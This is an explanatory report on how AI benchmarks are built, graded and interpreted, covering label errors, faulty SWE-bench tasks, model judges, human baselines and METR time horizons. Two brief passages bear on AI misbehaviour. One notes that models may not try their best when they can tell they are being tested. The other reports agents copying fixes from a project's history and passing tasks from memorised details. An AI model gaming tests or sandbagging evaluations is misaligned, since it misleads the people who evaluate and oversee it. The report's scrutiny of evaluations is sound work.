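Abilities predicted performance much better than size did, but the new method's lead over the earlier one could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637). About 70% of that lead came from one kind of task, reasoning about sequences of events. All 19 tasks came from the same collection, so we can't tell from the experiment how well the estimates would predict performance at work.

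*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces 18 rubrics for rating the questions themselves, from 0 to 5 or more, on demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding harder questions to the test would lower its accuracy but should leave this score about the same.

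The ratings also showed that a civil service examination that was supposed to test logical reasoning made considerable demands on most of the other abilities, and that several tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Those tests could not distinguish between models that were all well above that range, or all well below it.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models to forecast from an item's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. The average AUC across the models was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions predicted equally well on familiar tasks, but its AUC was only 0.79 on new tasks. The ratings therefore help most on new tasks, where a benchmark average is least informative, although predictions for new benchmarks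 are considerably less dependable.

Microsoft Research puts the method's accuracy on new tasks at about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 2025 preprint reports AUCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these models on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. Accuracy and AUC aren't interchangeable, because an AUC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are right.

Good predictions also don't establish that models have 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set. The ratings still capture much of what makes a question hard for a language model, so they could help someone choose a model for a new task even if it isn't settled what the abilities are.

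### What a ranking needs and what a claim needs

Hardt argues that a benchmark mainly provides a dependable ranking. If so, researchers can make progress without agreeing on what "reasoning" means. Advocates of validity theory reply that people use scores for much more than ranking, and that any claim about an ability, a risk or a deployment needs its own evidence.

Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that the two sides are mostly talking about different uses. A developer uses a benchmark as a compass, to see whether a change improved the model, and may waste a training run if the benchmark is wrong. A regulator or a hospital uses it as a certificate that a system is ready, and if it is wrong, other people suffer the consequences. This distinction explains much of the dispute, but a benchmark used as a compass also needs evidence to support it. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*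 (2025) accepts Hardt's case for rankings only when the models have trained on the same data, a condition that commercial language models don't meet.

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what each kind of claim requires. In simplified form:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model would do as well on more items like these | The items are independent of the model, come from one population and are numerous enough |
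| It would do as well on other benchmarks for the task | Results hold up across related problems, datasets and metrics |
| It is good at the task itself | The problem, data and metric capture what the task involves |
| No model could do much better | The models are varied, the training data are sufficient and nobody has left out important information |
| People should act on the score | The decision rule reflects the goals, treats groups fairly and has no harmful side effects |

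The conditions build on one another, so a claim about the task itself also needs the evidence for the two rows above it. A claim about a hidden ability such as reasoning needs all of this evidence, plus a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities, and test items that represent the behaviour the theory predicts.

For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka find good support for claims about rankings but much weaker support for claims about error rates. The original contest let a system make five guesses per image, so one that answered "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a photo of a miniature schnauzer would be right, while one that named two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier and two objects in the street would be wrong. About 20% of the images also had more than one plausible label. It is therefore hard to interpret the error rate as how often a system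 misclassifies images in general, but the models ranked in largely the same order under other metrics.

Their other case is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 teams tried to use years of survey data to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best score was 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a layoff in the family. These results support the claim that predictions from the data usually available will be poor, and a welfare office could reasonably act on that. They can't establish whether life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, as some researchers asked, because the data covered only 4,242 families but had nearly 13,000 variables, and the survey had missed important facts. For example, one child did better at school than predicted thanks to a strong network of people outside her immediate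 family, which the survey hadn't recorded.

Narrowing the claim is often the most practical remedy. Salaudeen and colleagues consider a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can answer questions in a linear algebra textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. Someone who needs only the first claim can use the score without a theory of reasoning.

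Desai and colleagues' results suggest that the argument from rankings holds better for capability tests than for safety tests. Their capability tests mostly agreed on which models were better, so a developer could use one as a rough guide even if its name was wrong. But many of the safety tests disagreed with others of the same name. A ranking on one of them is useful only to someone who cares about the specific behaviour it tests and knows what that behaviour is.

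Regulators need to know what a given level of performance means outside the test, as well as how models rank. The European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and companies with such models have more obligations. A company can run a small trial before it commits to a product, but Koyejo points out that a regulator often has to decide in advance from standardised evidence, while developers train towards whatever threshold the rule contains. Low scores on a test of dangerous abilities would be reassuring only if the test covered the ways a model could cause harm and the model did its best. It is harder to establish that the model did its best if it can tell that it is being tested.

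## Answer keys, automated tests and model judges

Every score depends on a grader, which may be a label on a photograph, a set of software tests, a person or another model. All of these are sometimes wrong, and their errors distort scores more as the systems under test improve.

### Wrong labels in classic test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged labels that looked improbable, and five paid workers then examined each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they examined only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, 5.8% for ImageNet and about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. The true rates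 may be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag.

The workers agreed on a different label for fewer than half of the wrong labels in ImageNet (1,428 of 2,916). In another 597 images, they saw both the labelled object and a second one. In the rest, they saw neither or couldn't agree.

On MNIST, the best programs are now marked wrong on about 13 of the 10,000 test images, and Northcutt and colleagues found 15 wrong labels. For ten of the 15, the workers who checked the labels agreed on a different digit. A program that read those ten as the workers did could score at most 99.90%, and to score higher it would have to match some of the wrong labels.

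Correcting the labels did not change the order of the models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose 6% of labels are wrong, and two models get 80% and 81% of the correctly labelled images right. Those images give the better model a lead of 0.94 percentage points in overall accuracy. To overtake it, the weaker model would have to match the wrong labels about 16 percentage points more often. Most pairs of models differ by more than one point, so the weaker model would usually need an even larger advantage on the wrong labels.

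Models can learn to match wrong labels. If the people who labelled the training images tended to call tigers cheetahs, the people who labelled the test images did too, and a large network can learn to repeat the mistake. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and did worse on the same images once people had corrected the labels. They calculate that on ImageNet with corrected labels, the small network ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%. The published ImageNet ranking still holds, but a company whose data has more labelling errors could pick the wrong model.

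### Broken items and saturation

Language models often answer in text, and benchmarks such as GSM8K grade those answers by exact match with a key. An item can be broken even when its key is right, because the grader may reject correct answers. If the key is "18", for example, a strict comparison fails a model that writes "18.00".

Suppose a share b of the items are broken, so that no system can pass them, and a system solves a share a of the rest. Its score is (1 − b)a, and it fails 1 − (1 − b)a of all items. Broken items therefore make up

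b / (1 − (1 − b)a)

of its failures. With b = 0.1:

| Share of sound items solved (a) | Score | Broken items as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 18% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 36% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 92% |

A developer who studies a system's failures will learn mostly about the system if it is the weakest one tested, but mostly about the benchmark if it is the strongest. Scores also bunch together near the top. A system that goes from solving 95% of the sound items to 99% makes a fifth as many real mistakes, yet its score rises by only 3.6 points.

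Broken items can cause a benchmark to saturate. When scores level off at 89%, the systems may have stopped improving or may have solved all the sound items, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. A score above 1 − b, where b is the fraction of broken items, is also a warning sign, because the system must be passing some broken items by other means, such as remembering what the grader expects.

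### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, turns past fixes to open-source software into tasks for agents. Each task is based on an issue (a report of a bug or a missing feature) that developers have already resolved in one of 12 Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader applies the agent's patch, its proposed change to the code, and runs two sets of hidden tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the developers' fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch has to pass every test in both sets.

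The developers wrote each task's tests to check their own change and had no reason to allow for other solutions, so some tests fail patches that work. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the 500 tasks as a more reliable test of whether models can fix real software, and companies soon quoted scores on them in most announcements of new models.

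### OpenAI's two audits

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

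In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the original fix. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working patch that uses a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the issue. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

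The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which its model had found hard. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and they would account for 82 of the about 96 failures of a system that scored 80.9%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI probed three frontier models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for at least some tasks. Contamination and strict tests make each other worse, because a good programmer can solve a sound task without having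 seen the fix, but memory may be the only way to pass when the tests require an arbitrary name that the task doesn't reveal.

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages. To supply details the issues left out, Scale AI added written requirements to each one, along with the names and signatures of new functions. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

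Frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on Pro in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. Software agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they put the number at 249 (34.1%). Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so more faults may remain. The faults fell into four groups, which don't all affect scores in the same way:

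| Fault | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests, which insist on details that the task doesn't state | Too low |
| Underspecified prompts, which leave out requirements that the tests check | Too low |
| Misleading prompts, which contradict the tests or point to the wrong behaviour | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests, which check only part of the requested feature | Too high |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified a single space but whose hidden test required two.

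If 30% of tasks were impossible, no model could have scored 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks must have been passable, either because their tests were weak or because models guessed or remembered the hidden details. Some agents had also copied the solution from the project's history. Readers can therefore conclude from the 30% figure that the score is unreliable, but not whether it is too high or too low.

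### Critics and repairs

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published the findings of both audits but not its verdict on each task, so others can't check the verdicts or remove the same tasks. Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", under which every score would come with the audit results, the hidden requirements and a separate score on any cleaner subset. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, removed 113 faulty tasks from Pro before using it. Just one of them came from OpenAI's audit, because the paper accepted only faults for which somebody had released evidence about the individual task.

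OpenAI was also judging a test on which its own product had done badly. According to The Decoder, its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. Pro's makers had the opposite interest and found even more to fix. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) removed 89 of the 731 tasks and repaired 391. Of the repairs, 223 changed only grading files, for example to stop the grader running unrelated tests, so the 66% of tasks removed or repaired is not the share of old grades that were wrong. But another 141 tasks, repaired or removed, had tests that depended on something the instructions never stated.

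The repairs took 23 engineers 404 hours. When the instructions were at fault, the engineers rewrote them, and a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the task from the new text. When the tests were at fault, they usually dropped the task, on the grounds that loosening a test changes what the benchmark measures. One task involved listing the applications on a Mac. Agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No system had solved the task in the earlier runs, but all five systems the engineers tried solved it after they added a sentence about removing the ".app" ending.

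On the 642 remaining tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5 scores 99.4%, failing four. At least one frontier model solves each task, so this time the saturation is real and not a result of faulty tasks. But 99.4% is not a reliable measure of the share of problems that Opus 5 solves correctly, for two reasons. First, Dan and colleagues looked for faults partly by examining the failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so they were more likely to find faults that had lowered those two models' scores. Second, they wrote almost no new tests. They removed 33 tasks with inadequate tests, but any weak tests they missed still let bad patches through.

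Dan and colleagues argue that a nearly saturated benchmark is still worth running, because most companies use cheaper models, which score as low as 87.2%, and because once every task is sound, a failure is a good reason to investigate the product. Scores on a set of 51 harder tasks range more widely, from 52.9% to 98.0%, but don't separate the four best systems.

### Tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak

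Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured how much overly strict tests distort the Verified leaderboard. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. Both models flagged the same 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%, as having tests that would reject some reasonable fixes. The thirty best submissions had solved, on average, 31% of those tasks and 88% of the rest.

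Difficult tasks might also attract such flags, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the suspect requirements, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. This time 61% passed. Looser tests also let some bad patches through, and when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Overly strict tests are the most likely explanation for most of the difference between the two rates. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the thirty submissions, which the paper treats as an upper limit.

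Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, examined the opposite error, in which tests accept wrong patches. They had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these, or about 20%. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

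It isn't always clear whether a test is too weak or too strict. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the task is to change how a database tool passes on a password. Their new test supplies a password that isn't text, such as a whole number, and 25 patches fail it. The developers' own fix handles this case, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention it. An engineer could reasonably say that the old test was too weak or that the new one is too strict.

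This may partly explain why estimates of wrong but accepted patches vary so much. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites 7.8% for three systems on Verified. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 34.4% for 4,487 accepted patches on five coding benchmarks. Counting these as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Its agent reads each patch, looks for a requirement the patch may violate and writes a test for it. The reference solution has to pass the new test, and a second agent has to confirm that the task asks for the behaviour. The figures aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks and systems differ, but a more determined search also finds more bugs, and this kind of search would find them in much of the software people use every day.

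Looser tests changed the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions in Aggarwal and Hu's study, and stronger tests changed the rank of all 30 in Yu and colleagues' study. ImageNet's ranking held despite wrong labels partly because its models' scores were far apart. On Verified, the five leading agents that Yu and colleagues retested originally scored within 2.4 points of one another, so a grading error of a few points can easily change their order.

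### Human raters

No answer key or software test can grade a summary or a conversation, so researchers ask people to rate them. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked how well papers describe this step. They listed 20 things readers need to know, such as how many people rated the texts, what instructions they were given and how often they agreed. They read 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. The median paper reported seven of the 20. About half included the instructions, 46% gave a measure of agreement and 9% reported statistics such as confidence intervals. None had used a power analysis to decide how many texts to rate.

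Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of an item, so reporting is probably worse than their results suggest. Without the missing details, readers can't tell whether a study was careful. The sample sizes are a more direct concern, with a median of 170 texts. If raters prefer system A on half of 170 texts, the 95% margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect a modest improvement.

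The paper recommends that every study include a short paragraph on the raters' background and training, their instructions, the number of items, how much the raters agreed and how the researchers settled disagreements. These details matter more now that researchers use human ratings to check model judges as well as to grade systems directly. If the human ratings are poor, a model judge that agrees with them is poor too.

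### Models as judges

A model judge reads a question and an answer and gives a mark, or reads two answers and picks the better one. It costs far less than a person and does not tire. About half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read used one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early systematic study, found that most judges favoured whichever answer came first. They also tended to prefer long answers, even when a shorter one was clearer or more accurate. The study had too little data to tell whether judges favoured their own writing, but *Metric Match* (2026) lists self-preference among the failures that later research has identified.

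An evaluator can offset the first bias by asking twice with the answers swapped. Length bias is harder to correct for, because a longer answer may really be better. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found them in strong judges too, though less often. On its overall measure of susceptibility, where lower is better, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 35.2 and the much stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.2. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

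A bias distorts a ranking most when it favours particular systems. If a judge scores every system five points too high, the order stays the same, but if it overrates only models from its own family, the order can change. The same could happen on ImageNet if one network had learned the labellers' mistakes.

Rubrics replace one broad judgement with a list of narrower ones. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scores code against weighted criteria developed with the maintainers of open-source projects. Some criteria are blocking, so a patch that fails any of them gets zero. The best model, Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) has an agent write tests to suit each submitted solution, following recipes from experts. The task instructions can then be as short as a colleague's message, whereas the Pro instructions Snorkel AI shows for comparison run to 6,008 characters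 and specify much of the design. Both methods can accept solutions that a fixed test would reject. But somebody still has to choose the weights or write the recipes, and the companies built these benchmarks themselves, so a buyer should want to see how often the grades match those of independent engineers.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Evaluators can use an imperfect judge if they know how often it is wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats a judge's verdicts as noisy labels, estimates its error rates from a small set of human labels, and accounts for those rates in the final test.

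On tasks with known answers, Aggarwal and Hu's pair of judges flagged 89.3% of the overly strict tasks and 4.3% of the sound ones. On all of Verified, the pair flagged 23.4%. If the true share of overly strict tasks is s, then 0.234 = 0.893s + 0.043(1 − s), which gives s = 22.5%. This is close to 23.4% because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. But the rate of false flags comes from only 94 sound tasks, and a rate of 10%, the top of its 95% interval, would lower the estimate to about 17%. The tasks with known answers were also clear cases, and judges probably make more mistakes on borderline ones.

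*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends the idea to evaluators who know only a range for each error rate, and to judges whose accuracy varies with the kind of answer. A judge that overrates answers from its own model family has different error rates for different models, so an evaluator who measures the rates on one model and applies them to another will correct the scores by the wrong amount.

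Another method adds the average difference between people and the judge to the judge's overall result:

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the answers that people checked

Suppose a model judge marks 10,000 answers and finds 80% of them right. People check a random 200 of the 10,000 and find 76% right, while the judge found 82% of the same 200 right. The judge's score was 6 points too high on this sample, so the corrected score is 80 − 6 = 74%. If the judge and the people disagreed on 24 of the 200 answers, the standard error is about 2.4 points, compared with 3.0 for the human labels alone. Using the judge improves precision as much as adding about 100 human labels would. If they had disagreed on only eight answers, four in each direction, the gain would have equaled more than 600 extra labels.

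A model judge saves fewer human labels when the model under test is as good as the judge. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. A judge no more accurate than the model will give at least 50 wrong verdicts, and an evaluator could do as well by calling every answer right. Hardt reports in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that whenever the judge is no more accurate than the model, even the best possible correction for the judge's errors is no better than doubling the number of human labels. With such a judge, a laboratory that would need 1,000 expert labels to evaluate its newest model still needs at least 500, whereas a company that uses a strong judge to check a small, cheap model may need far fewer.

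## Comparing machines with people

A human baseline is people's measured performance on the same test that a model takes. If a model scores 40% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, nobody can tell whether it is poor or better than most virologists until some virologists take the test. The practice is nearly as old as the held-out test set. Engineers who knew that people misread 15.7% of Highleyman's characters could see that a machine with a 20% error rate had limited room to improve.

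Which people to test depends on what the baseline is for. To check that a test is solvable, an evaluator needs only one person who can solve each item, which is why the engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro had a colleague solve the rewritten tasks from their text alone. To give a score meaning, the evaluator needs a group whose ability readers already understand, such as practising virologists. To claim that a model beats that group, the evaluator also needs a fair sample of its members, comparable time, tools and instructions for the people and the model, and a margin of error for both.

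"Human performance" also depends on how the evaluator combines people's answers. Suppose five people each answer 80% of a test correctly and make mistakes independently. The majority answer is then right about 94% of the time, so a model that scores 90% would beat each person but not the majority vote.

### The human error rate on ImageNet

For years, researchers quoted 5.1% as the human error rate on ImageNet. The figure came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2015) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that he practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, with five guesses for each, as the contest allowed. A second person, who practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% of 258 test images wrong.

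In February 2015, a Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94% and announced that its network had surpassed human-level performance. This was 0.16 percentage points lower than Karpathy's error, but his score came from 1,500 images and had a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, so the gap was too small to support the claim. Even a precise score would have described only one person with one amount of practice. About a quarter of his mistakes came from not realising that the right class was among the 1,000 options, which more practice could have fixed.

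For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues spent a year on a better comparison. They trained five people, who first recorded every label that fitted each of 40,000 images, so that neither people nor models would lose marks for naming a second object in the picture. The five then took the full test. Only the latest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five. People were still 4 points more accurate than the best model on the 590 classes of inanimate objects, which implies that the models did better than people on the remaining classes, such as breeds of dog.

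The study also helps interpret Recht and colleagues' replication of ImageNet. People were equally accurate on the old and new test images, but every model did worse on the new ones, so any added difficulty affected only the models.

### Crowd workers and "superhuman" reading

In SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, the answer to each question is a stretch of text from a Wikipedia passage. Several crowd workers answered each question, and the human score was how often one worker's answer exactly matched one of the others'. On the public leaderboard, that score was 82.3%. In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft scored 82.4% and 82.7%, and news reports announced that machines could read better than people.

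SQuAD's human baseline largely measured how often two workers chose the same start and end for the same answer. The workers had mostly understood the passages, and the SQuAD paper reported that mismatches usually came from including or leaving out inessential words. A system trained on nearly 90,000 examples could learn the workers' habits in choosing where answers start and end, but this would not show that it understood the passages. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) reported that adding a distracting sentence to each passage lowered the average score of 16 published systems from 75% to 36%, on a measure that gives credit for partial overlap.

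GLUE combined nine language tasks into one score. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave crowd workers brief instructions and 20 examples of each task, and measured a human score of 87.1. They called this a conservative estimate because the workers were not experts. Facebook's RoBERTa scored 88.5 about two months later. Models had about 390,000 training examples for one of the nine tasks, and BERT performed poorly when Nangia and Bowman gave it very little training data. This difference in preparation doesn't matter to someone who only wants the task done, but it matters a great deal for a claim that machines understand or learn language as well as people do.

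Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found similar problems in SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE. Researchers had often scored people on a small part of the test and models on all of it, some answer keys were wrong, and papers said little about who the human test-takers were or how much they were paid. Because of these faults, it is unknown whether people or models would do better in a fair comparison.

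### What a baseline should report

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines that draws on measurement theory. The researchers applied it to 115 published baselines and concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure differences between people and models.

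Comparisons often test too few people, and a long test can hide this. Suppose ten doctors each answer 1,000 questions and average 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between doctors. For a claim about doctors in general, the sample size is ten. The 95% margin is about 11 points either way, so a model that scores 78% is not clearly better than the average doctor. The way people are recruited can also change their average score. So can the way they are paid, because someone who earns the same for a careless answer has little reason to check it.

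*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one evaluation. A developer that uses a human baseline should describe who the people were, how it recruited them, how they scored, how their test differed from the model's and what it did to get their best performance. A developer without one should explain why and offer another comparison. The standard covers only reporting, so a badly designed evaluation could still meet every criterion that applies.

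Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, all written before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report for some evaluation, but no single evaluation came close to meeting that many. OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one laboratory test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any evaluation, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19. No report stated what result would have disproved its conclusions.

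Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the six tests. Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. A score below expert level can help a developer rule out a risk, but Gemini's scores could not be used that way.

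The added baseline also has a flaw, which Reed and colleagues disclose. On the virology test, the experts had to pick out every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. Switching from the easier format to the harder one lowered o3's score from 59% to 44%. Its predecessor, o1, had also scored 59% in the easier format but fell to 35%, so the switch revealed a difference between the two models.

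### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

Agents work on tasks that can take a person minutes or days, so the percentage of tasks an agent solves means little unless we know how long the tasks are. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed a different measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. It describes how difficult the task is, not how long the agent takes, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

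*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR times professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A review of the original paper adds that METR paid extra for speed or success and stopped people after eight hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if two people finish in two and eight hours, it is √(2 × 8), or four hours. METR runs each agent six times on each task.

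For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the agent's ability and β is how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gives METR's figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. With t in minutes, those two points fix the curve at α ≈ 4.01 and β ≈ 0.565. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. The curve predicts a 66% chance on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour one.

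These are averages over many tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest. On a given two-hour job, then, it will usually either succeed consistently or fail consistently, and a manager can't tell from the horizon which to expect.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file for several later models:

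| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

From Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by about 40%. Someone who needs dependable work would see a much smaller improvement than the 50% horizon suggests, though the intervals are wide enough that the difference between the two growth rates could be noise.

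The intervals widened because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the human completion times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. She reports that only 19 tasks were longer than eight hours and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

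METR replaced the chart in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

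### Disputes about the time horizon

METR chose tasks that are self-contained and that a program can grade, and most real work is neither. In its original paper, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR scored the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons again grew roughly exponentially, but their lengths differed greatly between areas, so a week-long horizon in software doesn't imply a week-long horizon in any other area.

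The choice of tasks can also affect the trend. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The new estimate is barely compatible with the old one, whose interval ran from 129 to 211 days.

METR's measurements of how long tasks take people have errors in both directions. METR says its figures probably overstate how long an expert needs, because the people it times are new to each project. But the average leaves out people who give up, even after eight hours, which makes a task look shorter than it is for a typical professional. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error as large as the spread between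 people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Such errors hardly affect the growth rate, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. An error that grows with task length, however, would affect the growth rate. If METR assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, the times for long tasks would be misleadingly short, and METR has not released the data that would show whether it did.

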